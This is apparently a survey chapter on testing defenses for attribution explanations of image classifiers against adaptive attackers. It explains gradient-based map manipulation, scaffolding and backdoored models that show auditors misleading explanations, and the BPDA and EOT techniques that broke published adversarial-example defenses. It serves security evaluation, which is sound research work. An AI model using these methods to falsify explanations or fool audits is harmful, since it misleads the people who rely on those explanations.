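# Testing defenses for attribution explanations against adaptive attackers

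## Attribution maps, attacks on them, and what makes an attack adaptive

An attribution method scores how much each feature of an input, such as a pixel in a photograph, a word in a film review or a column in a loan application, contributed to a machine-learning model's prediction. People use the scores to debug models, audit them for bias, or decide whether to believe a particular output. For example, a doctor whose software labels a pathology slide malignant will want to see which part of the slide led to that label. Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly shown that someone who can alter the input or the model can often redirect the scores without changing the prediction. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) lists some twenty works on defenses, and more have followed. It is much less clear how many of those defenses would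 survive an attacker who had studied them.

An explainer is a method that computes a relevance score for each feature, and these scores together form an attribution map. An attribution map computed from gradients on an image is usually called a saliency map.

### How explainers compute a map

Let $f(x)$ be the list of class scores that a model outputs for an input $x$, let $f_c(x)$ be the score of the predicted class $c$, and let $h(x)$ be the map. The simplest explainer, gradient saliency, takes the derivative of the winning score with respect to each pixel:

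$$h(x) = \left|\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

A pixel gets a high score if a tiny change to it would change $f_c$ a lot. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, describes the resulting maps as noisy and scattered for deep networks, whose output varies irregularly over the input space.

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $\bar{x}$ (often all zeros) to $x$, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

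$$h(x) = (x-\bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c(\bar{x}+t(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x}\,dt$$

Here $\odot$ denotes feature-by-feature multiplication. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output at $x$ and at the baseline.

Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, whose layers produce grids of activations that keep the spatial layout of the image. It takes the grids $a_k$ of a late layer, usually the last convolutional one, and weights each by $w_k$, the average gradient of $f_c$ with respect to the activations in that grid. It then sums the weighted grids and enlarges the result to the size of the image: $h(x) = \text{upscale}(\sum_k w_k a_k)$. The maps are coarse but easy to read, and Grad-CAM is among the most widely used explainers.

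LIME and KernelSHAP are perturbation explainers. They need no access to the model's weights, because they only query the model on altered copies of the input. For an image, LIME

1. cuts the picture into segments;
2. makes copies in which a random selection of segments is plain gray, with about 2,000 queries by default;
3. obtains from the model, for each copy, the probability of the class it first predicted;
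4. fits a linear model that predicts this probability from which segments remain, and reports the coefficients as scores.

KernelSHAP also fits a linear model to such queries, but it weights them so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a payoff among players. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the model's output when that feature is revealed, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the features. Both explainers query the model on inputs that may not resemble any real photograph or loan file. The scaffolding attack exploits this by using a model that behaves well on inputs that look like explainer queries and differently on real ones.

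### The standard attack on the input

Baniecki and Biecek credit the first attack on an explainer to Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that changes the attribution map as much as possible without changing any pixel by more than $\epsilon$ or altering the predicted class. At each step, the attack computes how a measure of the change in the map depends on each pixel, shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the measure, and clips the result to the limit. The experiments repeated this step 300 times. Depending on the measure, the attack lowers the relevance of the $k$ pixels that had ranked highest, moves the map's center of mass away from its original position, or concentrates relevance in a region the attacker chooses. In one example, the network still labeled a picture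 as a trailer truck, but the map highlighted a cloud above the truck.

Ghorbani and colleagues also explain why such small changes suffice. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the gradient by approximately $H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of the score's second derivatives. In the simplest nonlinear model, the score is a function of one weighted sum $w^\top x$. If the attacker moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the relative change in each feature's attribution score is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of pixels, so tiny changes add up in a large image. In this model the same perturbation also changes the prediction. But in deeper networks, tested on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the direction that most disturbed the map lay largely at right angles to the one that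 most disturbed the prediction. Attackers can therefore mount a prediction-preserving attack, which changes the map but not the prediction.

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that gradient saliency still computes the network's true gradient at the attacked input. The fault is in the network, whose gradient changes so much between neighboring inputs. Whether to repair the explainer or the network is still an open question, and defenses differ in which one they try to repair.

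The attack that most later work takes as its starting point comes from Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. Their attacker wants one particular map. In their running example she has a photograph of a dog, $x$, and wants the network to go on seeing a dog while the explainer returns the map of a cat photograph, $h^t$. She searches for an altered image $x'$ that makes this loss small:

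$$\mathcal{L}(x') = \|h(x')-h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(x')-f(x)\|^2$$

The first term is the distance between the current map and the target map. The second penalizes any change in the model's output, including the scores of classes the model did not predict, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of this penalty. The attacker computes the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to the pixels, takes a small step that reduces $\mathcal{L}$, clips the pixels to valid values, and repeats this 1,500 times for most explainers. The formula does not limit the size of the perturbation. Dombrowski and colleagues measured it afterwards, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues fixed a limit in advance.

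This procedure fails as written on most image networks of the period because they use the activation function $\text{relu}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which consists of two straight lines joined at a kink. This makes the whole network piecewise linear, so its gradient and saliency map are constant within each piece. To shrink the first term of the loss, the attacker needs to know how the map changes as the pixels change. This is a second derivative of the network, which is zero everywhere except at the kinks, where it does not exist.

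A one-pixel network shows the problem. Let $f(x)=\text{relu}(3x)$ and $x=0.5$. The saliency is 3, and an attacker who wants it to be 0 need only push $x$ below zero. But the derivative of the saliency at 0.5 is 0, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. Dombrowski and colleagues replace relu during the search with a smooth approximation:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z)=\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z})$$

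With $\beta=1$, the saliency of the one-pixel network at 0.5 becomes 2.45 and its slope 1.34, so the attacker knows to decrease $x$. With $\beta=10$, the approximation is much closer to the real network, but the slope falls below 0.00003. Raising $\beta$ therefore makes the approximation more faithful but weakens the signal that guides the attack. Dombrowski and colleagues got slightly better results when they started at $\beta=10$ and raised it to 100 during the search. They tested each final image on the original relu network, so the approximation could not make the attack look more successful than it was. Ghorbani and colleagues had already used the same technique, which they describe in a footnote.

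The device matters beyond this one attack. Someone who ran the search without it would see no change in the map and might conclude that the network was robust. When a defense makes the gradients useless to the attacker but leaves the vulnerability in place, researchers call it gradient masking. An ordinary relu network masks the relevant gradient even without a defense. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) also gives second derivatives as a reason why robustness tests of attributions require a lot of computation. An evaluator with little compute therefore has an incentive to run a weaker attack than a determined attacker would.

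The attack works very well against undefended networks. Dombrowski and colleagues tested it on six explainers, using 100 randomly selected ImageNet photographs for each and the VGG-16 image classifier. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets, the altered images looked almost the same as the originals, and no classification changed. The median change in the network's output was around 0.001. Results were comparable on three other network designs, and the attack also worked on CIFAR-10. The six explainers include gradient saliency and Integrated Gradients but not Grad-CAM, LIME or KernelSHAP. The evidence for those three comes from other attacks.

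### Measuring how far a map has moved

Claims about attacks and defenses depend on how one compares two maps, and the common measures can disagree. Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring features that two maps have in common. Spearman's rank correlation compares the whole ordering of the features, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. Both ignore the size of the scores. Mean squared error takes size into account by averaging the squared differences between scores, pixel by pixel. The structural similarity index, developed for judging image quality, compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and approaches 1 for similar pictures. Dombrowski and colleagues use mean squared error, structural similarity and the ordinary (Pearson) correlation to compare both the maps and the images.

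Two maps of a four-pixel image, (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2), have a top-2 overlap of 100 percent, a top-1 overlap of zero, a rank correlation of 0.6 and a mean squared error of 0.01. A defender could cite the top-2 overlap to argue that the maps agree, while an attacker could cite the top-1 overlap to argue that they differ. Mean squared error is also hard to interpret on its own. If the scores of a 50,000-pixel map sum to one, a typical score is about 0.00002, so even a badly wrong map produces a tiny error.

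On real images too, a low top-$k$ overlap alone is weak evidence that a human reader would be misled. When Ghorbani and colleagues changed every pixel at random by $\epsilon = 8$, on average fewer than 30 percent of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1,000, yet they report that the overall shape of the maps stayed much the same. Their deliberate attacks did far more damage by every measure. Of the measures they tried, how far the map's center of mass moved agreed best with what people see.

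Whether an attack succeeds also depends on which reference map is used. Dombrowski's attacker succeeds when the map comes close to the target. A fooling rate summarizes this success as the share of inputs whose maps end up within a set distance of the target. An attacker who only wants to destroy the explanation succeeds when the map ends up far from the original. A defense may keep every map from reaching the target and still let maps move far from the original, so a low fooling rate is weak evidence that the defense stops the second attacker.

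### What the attacker controls and what she wants

*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), by Noppel and Wressnegger, sorts attacks by what the attacker can manipulate, which may be something other than the input. An attacker who manipulates the input may have to keep each change small, find one change that works on many inputs, or change only a patch of the image. Most of the literature studies additive perturbations, which add a small, bounded amount to each feature. Shifting or recoloring an image falls outside that class.

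An attacker who controls the model can retrain its weights or replace it. To avoid detection, the altered model must either match the original's accuracy on test data or agree with its predictions on almost all inputs. Some attacks change both the model and the input. For example, a backdoored model produces normal attribution maps unless an input contains a secret trigger, such as a small sticker.

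The strongest attacker controls the whole system, including the code that produces the explanation. Noppel and Wressnegger describe an operator who makes decisions with a biased model, trains a set of unbiased substitutes, and shows the customer an explanation of whichever substitute comes closest to the real decision. Hardening the explainer does not help if the operator does not have to run it on the real model. In his 2026 thesis, Noppel adds a separate category for attacks that tamper with the training data.

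What she wants is a separate matter from what she controls. Noppel and Wressnegger classify goals by what happens to the prediction and what happens to the map. Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, add the explanation-only goal, which gives five:

| Goal | Prediction | Map | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | alter | ignore | an ordinary adversarial example, an image altered so that the model misclassifies it |
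| Explanation-preserving | alter | preserve | a misclassified image that keeps the map of the clean one |
| Explanation-only | ignore | alter | a ruined map, whatever the label |
| Prediction-preserving | preserve | alter | the dog with the cat's map |
| Dual | alter | alter | a wrong label with a map that sends the analyst after a false lead |

An attacker who alters the map may aim for a fixed target map, any map far from the original, or a target that depends on the input, such as the original map with its high and low scores swapped.

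A defense against an attacker with one of these goals can help an attacker with another. Suppose a hospital wants to stop a prediction-preserving attacker, so it requires any two nearby scans with the same predicted class to have similar maps. This doesn't cover an attacker who also changes the class, so the hospital extends the requirement to all nearby scans, whatever their class. But an explanation-preserving attacker alters a malignant scan slightly so that the network labels it benign. She wants the map to look the same as before so that it doesn't alert the radiologist, and the extended requirement helps her by keeping the two maps similar.

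The hospital could instead require the map to change visibly whenever the class flips. But then an attacker who wants a wrong label and any map unlike the original can get both by flipping the class. Noppel and Wressnegger conclude that the properties a defender needs against different attackers may conflict, but leave open how much. The conflict depends on the attacker being able to flip the prediction within the permitted change. A network that resisted ordinary adversarial examples would prevent this, and the hospital could then insist on stable maps with much less risk.

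### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is designed without regard to the defense being tested. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on defenses against adversarial examples, defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defense is fully specified. The attacker uses everything she knows about the defense and is restricted only by the threat model, which states her goals, her knowledge and the changes she is allowed to make.

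Ghorbani and colleagues suggested that coarsening the input values might make maps harder to manipulate. A hypothetical defense of this kind illustrates the difference between static and adaptive attacks. Pixel intensities run from 0 to 255, and the defender rounds each to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing the image to the network and the explainer. A static attacker prepares her perturbation on the network without rounding and changes each pixel by 5. A pixel at 160 becomes 165, and rounding returns it to 160. If intensities are evenly spread, rounding removes about two thirds of her changes and enlarges the rest from 5 to 16. This disrupts the perturbation, so the map may well return to something like the original, and the defender reports a success.

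An attacker who knows about the rounding looks for pixels near a boundary. A pixel at 167 rounds to 160, but one at 168 rounds to 176, so the defense turns her change of 1 into a change of 16. She also includes the rounding in her search. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, which would stall gradient descent just as relu does, so she computes gradients as if rounding left the pixel unchanged, then applies the true rounding when she checks the result. The defender's experiment could not have revealed this because it tested only an existing attack that did not account for the rounding.

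Whether an attack is adaptive therefore depends on the defense it is used against. The softplus attack is adapted only to relu networks, so it is static against any later defense unless someone reworks it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) found that papers on adversarial examples often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense and called it adaptive, without considering how to change it for the new defense.

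Tramèr and colleagues describe a white-box attacker as someone who has the model's architecture, its weights and any other necessary information, which for attribution maps includes the explainer. Hahnemann and colleagues count at least 150 explanation methods and point out that a defender could pick among them at random, which would force the attacker to guess. A fair adaptive test would then tell the attacker which methods could be picked and with what probability, but not which one was picked, and let her target the average over those methods. If the defender changes the defense after seeing her results, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive, and she has to start again with the new version.

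## The precedent: broken defenses against adversarial examples

Before anyone attacked attribution maps, researchers attacked predictions with adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that a model misclassifies. Many papers proposed defenses, and other researchers later re-tested a good number of them with attacks built for the purpose. These defenses often have two figures measured under the same limits, one from the defense's own authors and one from an informed attacker. The figure is usually robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly when the attacker may change each image within a stated limit.

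### Defensive distillation

The last step of most classifiers is the softmax, which turns raw class scores, called logits, into probabilities that add up to one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed dividing the logits by a constant $T$, the temperature, during training. The defender

1. trains a first network at a high temperature, such as $T=100$;
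2. records its probabilities for every training image, so that a handwritten digit might count as 80 percent a 7 and 20 percent a 1;
3. trains a second network, also at temperature $T$, to reproduce those probabilities;
4. puts the second network into use with $T=1$.

Defensive distillation cut the attack's success rate on one network from 95 percent to under 0.5 percent. Papernot and colleagues attributed the drop to the gradients available to the attacker, which had shrunk by a factor of $10^{30}$. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defense also stopped the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel once by a fixed amount. Neither attack took account of the defense, so both tests were static.

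That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that the tiny gradients were an artifact of the temperature. Suppose an ordinary network gives the right class a logit 5 higher than its only rival. The rival then has a probability of about 0.7 percent, and its gradient is usable. A network trained at $T=100$ learns to make the gap about 500, because dividing by $T$ brings it back to 5. But once the defender sets $T=1$, the rival's probability is about $10^{-217}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the gradient is also zero. Carlini and Wagner found that the average total size of the logits was 5.8 in the undistilled network and 482 in the distilled one.

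The original attack could avoid the softmax by using the gradients of the logits. But it then gave as much weight to a very unlikely class's logit rising from −100 to −90 as to the leading class's logit falling from 10 to 0, although only the second change affects the prediction. Larger logits made this error worse.

Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack with two small changes. They divided the logits by $T$ again before computing gradients and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The attack's success rate on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, rose from 0.45 to 96.4 percent, and it changed under 5 percent of the pixels on average. It succeeded on 86 percent of images against a network trained without distillation, so distillation had added no security. A month later, their *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced three stronger attacks that always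 succeeded, with or without distillation. Papernot and McDaniel acknowledged in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers could now evade the original defense, and they proposed a variant.

### Ten detectors

A defender who cannot classify adversarial examples correctly might still detect them and refuse to answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) re-tested ten detectors from seven papers.

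Carlini and Wagner began with an attacker who doesn't know there is a detector. Any useful detector should be able to handle such an attacker. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than originally reported because the attack was stronger. One detector, a small network that reads the classifier's inner layers, had caught 99 percent of the images made by simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81 percent and also flagged 28 percent of ordinary images.

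Next they gave the attacker full knowledge and wrote a loss function for each detector that rewarded fooling both the classifier and the detector. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. Several had relied on quirks of particular datasets. For example, one detector worked on MNIST because the border pixels of real digits are nearly always zero, while existing attacks changed them. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs. Another detector flagged images whose inner representation looked unlike the training data, but on CIFAR-10, 80 percent of adversarial images looked more typical than their originals.

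The strongest detector ran the network 30 times, each time with a different random set of neurons switched off, and flagged an image if the outputs disagreed. It still caught 60 percent of the altered images in the first adaptive attack, which Carlini and Wagner attributed to their loss function, whose size varied too much for gradient descent to work well. They replaced it with the average loss over many fixed random versions of the network, and the attack succeeded 98 percent of the time. The defense still forced the attacker to make changes about five times larger on CIFAR-10, though they remained invisible. An evaluator who stopped after the first attack could have truthfully reported that the detector had resisted an adaptive attack.

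### Obfuscated gradients and two ways around them

Distillation had failed because of gradient masking, and the problem turned out to be common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as able to withstand white-box attackers, but without proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the design of the defense made the gradients useless. The three researchers broke six of these seven completely and one partially, while keeping to the limits set in each paper.

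Athalye and colleagues distinguish three kinds of obfuscation. Gradients are shattered when a step such as rounding has no usable derivative. They are stochastic when the defense makes random choices, so each calculation gives a different answer. They vanish or explode when the defense chains together so many computations that the derivative shrinks toward zero or grows extremely large.

Two techniques dealt with most of these cases, and they recur throughout the later literature. The first replaces a non-differentiable step with a differentiable stand-in, and its name is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. To compute a gradient, software first runs the input forward through the network and then works backward through the layers, multiplying derivatives. The attacker leaves the defense's real step in place on the forward pass and uses the stand-in only on the backward pass.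 If the defense cleans an image with a function $g$ that changes it only slightly, so that $g(x)\approx x$, the natural stand-in is to treat $g$ as if it did nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

The attack on rounding in the previous section replaced the rounding step only on the backward pass. The softplus attack on attribution maps differs slightly because it replaces relu on both passes. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing a step on both passes made their attack far weaker against one of the defenses and useless against another.

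The second technique, Expectation over Transformation or EOT, averages gradients over the defense's randomness. If $f_r$ is the model when the defense makes the random choices $r$, the attacker draws $n$ samples $r_1,\dots,r_n$ at every step and follows the average gradient:

$$\bar{g}(x)=\frac{\nabla_x f_{r_1}(x)+\dots+\nabla_x f_{r_n}(x)}{n}$$

For example, suppose the slope for some pixel averages +1 across random draws, with a standard deviation of 5. If the slopes follow a bell curve, a single draw gives the right direction 58 percent of the time, while the average of 40 draws gives it about 90 percent of the time. The attacker needs to know how the defense makes its random choices, but not which ones it will make.

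The table gives the results for four of the broken defenses, without adversarial training.

| Defense | What it does | Obfuscation | Robust accuracy, authors' test | After adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones | shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | rebuilds the image, for instance from patches of clean images | shattered and stochastic | over 60% | 0% |
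| Random resizing and padding | changes the image's size and position at random | stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | moves the image toward one that a generative model finds more likely | vanishing | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding was also combined with adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs generated during training. The original paper reported 80 percent accuracy under a white-box attack. The new attack reduced this to 30 percent, which is worse than adversarial training achieves alone. The original results already showed that the white-box attack was a poor one, because adversarial examples made for a different network had lowered accuracy further, to 67 percent. An attacker who knows more about the model should never do worse than one who knows less.

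### Thirteen defenses whose authors had tried adaptive attacks

Authors took the criticism seriously. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defenses tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then chose thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences and found a stronger attack on every one. For attribution defenses, the number broken matters less than the fact that most of the thirteen papers already contained an adaptive test.

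The original evaluations were real attempts, and they still missed attacks built entirely from known techniques.

ME-Net is a good example because attacking it requires both BPDA and EOT. The defense deletes random pixels from an image and fills the gaps by matrix estimation, which reconstructs a grid of numbers by assuming it has a simple overall structure. The deletions should break up the attacker's carefully arranged perturbation, while the reconstruction keeps the broad shapes. The network trains on many such reconstructions of each image, so it should also learn to ignore small variations.

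The original evaluation of ME-Net was fairly thorough. Its main white-box attack used BPDA, treating the whole deletion and reconstruction step on the backward pass as if it left the image unchanged. The evaluation also included several restarts of this attack from different points, attacks that use only the model's outputs, and two attacks designed specifically for ME-Net. Tramèr and colleagues repeated the main attack on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 of the 255 intensity steps per pixel, and got similar results, with a robust accuracy of 35 percent for the standard version and 50 percent for the version with adversarial training.

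The attack was weak because it handled randomness poorly. Each step followed the gradient for a single random set of deleted pixels, but the next step faced a different set. Restarting the attack doesn't solve this, because every new run follows equally unreliable gradients. The two specially designed attacks did worse than the main one, which suggests that they weren't designed to address this problem.

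Tramèr and colleagues kept BPDA but averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions at each step. Robust accuracy fell from 35 to 15 percent for standard ME-Net and from 50 to 32 percent for the adversarially trained version. The same network with adversarial training alone scores over 40 percent, so adding ME-Net made it less robust, probably because the defenders had used the weak attack to generate their training examples.

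Training on damaged and repaired images still apparently made ME-Net's network itself slightly more robust. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked the network without the deletion and reconstruction step and could not push its accuracy below 10 percent, whereas an ordinary network's accuracy falls to about zero.

### What survived, and where image robustness stands now

Adversarial training held up best. In the form that Madry and colleagues proposed, the defender looks for network weights $\theta$ that keep the loss $\ell$ low even on the worst permitted version of each training image $x$ with label $y$:

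$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is an attack that the defender runs throughout training. Athalye and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 47 percent on CIFAR-10 and could not refute the original paper's claims. The model still failed on more than half the images under attack, and training against one kind of change gives limited protection against others.

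Certified defenses also survived, because a certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated size, however it is found, can change an output by more than a stated amount. Athalye and colleagues therefore left them out of their study. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, note that certified defenses often make predictions much slower or do worse than adversarial training against actual attacks.

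The main public record of progress is RobustBench, a leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Its top-ranked CIFAR-10 model, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. It classifies 93.68 percent of unaltered images correctly and 73.71 percent under attack, again with changes of up to 8 intensity steps. The accuracy under attack is a large improvement on 47 percent, but the attacks still cause the model to misclassify about a fifth of the test images.

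The second-ranked entry shows that the old mistakes are still possible. MeanSparse adds an operation to an adversarially trained network. It scored 75.28 percent under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but only 73.10 percent once the attack used BPDA. AutoAttack does not adapt to such additions, and it also succeeded only partly against two defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely.

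Huang and colleagues report that all the competitive models on the leaderboard rely on adversarial training. The leaderboard excludes defenses that make random choices or run an optimization loop at prediction time, because adaptive attacks often break them. Such attacks also often break newer defenses that use image-generating diffusion models to clean the input. The leaderboard may lag behind research, since the 98 models that *VanillaBench* (2026) took from it for this CIFAR-10 setting date from 2018 to 2024. Huang and colleagues have since improved on a leading recipe, but their method is still a form of adversarial training.

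More data and larger models will probably help only up to a point. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90 percent, partly because some of the attacked images fool people too. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judge in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that networks are still far less robust than human vision after a decade of work. They point out that any robust accuracy measured by running attacks is an upper bound, because a better attack could lower it.

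### Five ways a robustness test fails

The re-tests found the same few faults again and again, and each can occur in a test of an attribution defense.

The simplest fault is a weak optimizer. The attack has the right goal but stops too early or takes badly chosen steps. One of the thirteen defenses trained several networks to disagree in their lower-ranked guesses, and its paper reported a robust accuracy of 48.4 percent after attacks of 10 steps. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell to 26 percent. It fell to 10 percent with 250 steps and to 7 percent with three attempts per image, and a different kind of attack then brought it to zero. None of these changes required insight into the defense. Attacks on attribution maps are especially prone to this fault because each step takes so much computation.

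An attack can also optimize the wrong loss, and more steps won't fix that. Another defense had one detector per class and accepted an image only if the detector for the predicted class approved it. The attack in the defense's original evaluation first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among all the detectors for wrong classes, even if the classifier had predicted a different class and that score didn't matter. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn, making the classifier predict it and raising the score of its detector, and kept the best result. With the detectors set to reject 5 percent of normal images, robust accuracy fell from 30 to 11 percent. Tramèr and colleagues had initially expected this defense to hold, because its authors seemed to have done everything right.

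Some defenses mask gradients deliberately. The k-Winners-Take-All defense keeps only the $k$ largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which activations survive, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient at any one point is a poor guide to the output nearby. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 noisy copies of the image at each step of their attack, which cut the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained version from 50 percent to 0.16 percent. ReLU networks already cause masking, so anyone evaluating an attribution defense has to deal with it even if the defense adds none.

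A narrow threat model leaves out attackers the defense will have to face. Much of the Mixup Inference paper is about an attacker unaware of the defense, which blends each input with other images before classifying it. The model scored 63.4 percent against that attacker and about 57 percent against the paper's own adaptive attack. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in the attack, the score was 43.9 percent, almost the same as the 42.5 percent of the model without the defense. The random resizing paper dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as computationally impossible, and EOT then did essentially that. A test of defenses for attribution maps can also define the attacker's goal too narrowly, for instance by including only attackers who want one particular target map.

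The last fault is to assume that combining weak defenses must produce a strong one. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, combined three of the ten detectors and rejected an image if any of them flagged it as adversarial. The average change needed to fool the classifier, measured as the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, rose only from 0.11 to 0.18 and was still imperceptible. This is partly because one altered image often fools several detectors. Images made to fool either of the two detectors based on neural networks also fooled the third, statistical detector more than 90 percent of the time. Images made to fool the statistical detector fooled the other two only about 20 percent of the time, so the detectors did differ, but an attacker could still beat all three by optimizing against them at once.

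Combining defenses designed to complement each other did not work much better. Feature squeezing compares the model's prediction for an image with its predictions for two altered copies, one with fewer color levels and one smoothed. Reducing the color levels is meant to remove small changes to many pixels, and smoothing is meant to remove large changes to a few. The reported detection accuracy was 99.74 percent in a static test on equal numbers of normal and adversarial images. Warren He and colleagues evaded the detector on every image they tried. On CIFAR-10, evading the combined detector took a smaller change than evading color reduction alone (0.60 against 0.95), probably because their attack on color reduction had not found the smallest change that works.

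## Smoothing the explanation

An attacker can change what a saliency map highlights because a network's gradient changes sharply between neighboring inputs. Smoothing defenses compute the map from a smoother version of the network and leave the original unchanged. Its predictions stay the same, and a user can apply smoothing to someone else's model without retraining it. Dombrowski and colleagues proposed one such defense in the same paper as their attack, and they attacked both the smoothed and unsmoothed maps.

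### The curvature bound

Suppose an image has only two pixels, so that every possible image is a point on a sheet of paper. Contour lines on the sheet connect images to which the network gives the same score for the winning class. The gradient at any point is perpendicular to the contour through it. An attacker who must preserve the prediction by keeping this score constant can only move along a contour. Where the contour is nearly straight, the gradient keeps almost the same direction and the saliency map hardly changes, but where it bends sharply, a small move can change the map a lot. The contours of a ReLU network consist of straight pieces that meet at corners, and the gradient changes direction abruptly at each corner.

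Curvature measures how fast the perpendicular turns. A circle of radius 10 has a curvature of 1/10, so a walk of length 1 along it turns the perpendicular by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. On a circle of radius 0.5, the same walk turns it by about 115 degrees. With thousands of pixels, the contour becomes a surface that can bend differently in each direction. Let $\lambda_{max}$ be its largest curvature in any direction, and let $n(x)$ be the gradient map scaled to length 1. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that for two nearby images $p$ and $p_0$ with the same score,

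$$\|n(p)-n(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{max}|\, d(p,p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d(p,p_0)$$

Here $d$ is the length of the shortest path between the images along the surface. The second inequality applies to a network that uses softplus with parameter $\beta$ in place of relu, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. A smaller $\beta$ rounds off the corners and so lowers the limit on how much the map can change.

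The bound has two weaknesses as a guarantee. First, it measures distance along the surface, and if the surface winds a lot, two images that differ very little pixel by pixel can be far apart along it. Second, nobody has calculated a useful value for $C$. The proof bounds the network's derivatives by multiplying the weight norms of all its layers, and for a network of 16 layers the product can be enormous. The theorem therefore gives a defender a reason to lower $\beta$, but it doesn't show how much protection a particular $\beta$ provides.

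### β-smoothing, SmoothGrad and Uniform Gradient

β-smoothing follows directly from the bound. The defender replaces every relu with softplus, sets $\beta$ to about 1, and computes the map from this altered network. She still takes the prediction from the original. The attacker in Dombrowski's experiments used the same replacement with a much larger $\beta$, because she wanted to stay close to the real network.

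In the one-pixel network $f(x)=\text{relu}(3x)$, an attacker who moves $x$ from 0.01 to −0.01 reduces the plain saliency from 3 to 0. With smoothing at $\beta=1$, the same move reduces the saliency only from 1.52 to 1.48.

SmoothGrad is older. Smilkov and colleagues introduced it in 2017 to make saliency maps less speckled, and the idea of using it as a defense came later. It adds random noise to the image several times and averages the gradients:

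$$g(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla f_c(x+\varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

SmoothGrad adds noise to each pixel value, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The number of noisy copies $N$ is usually between 10 and 50, so SmoothGrad takes 10 to 50 times as much computation as β-smoothing, which needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

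For a network with one layer, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that β-smoothing gives the same map as SmoothGrad with infinitely many copies and noise from a nearly bell-shaped distribution. A smaller $\beta$ corresponds to wider noise. The proof does not extend to deeper networks, where they observe only that the two methods' maps look alike.

In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) added a third variant, Uniform Gradient, which works like SmoothGrad but draws its noise from a uniform distribution with a fixed radius $r$. They took the idea from computer graphics, where software smooths a bumpy surface by replacing each point with an aggregate of its neighbors. They also proposed a training-based defense that makes a network's gradients smoother.

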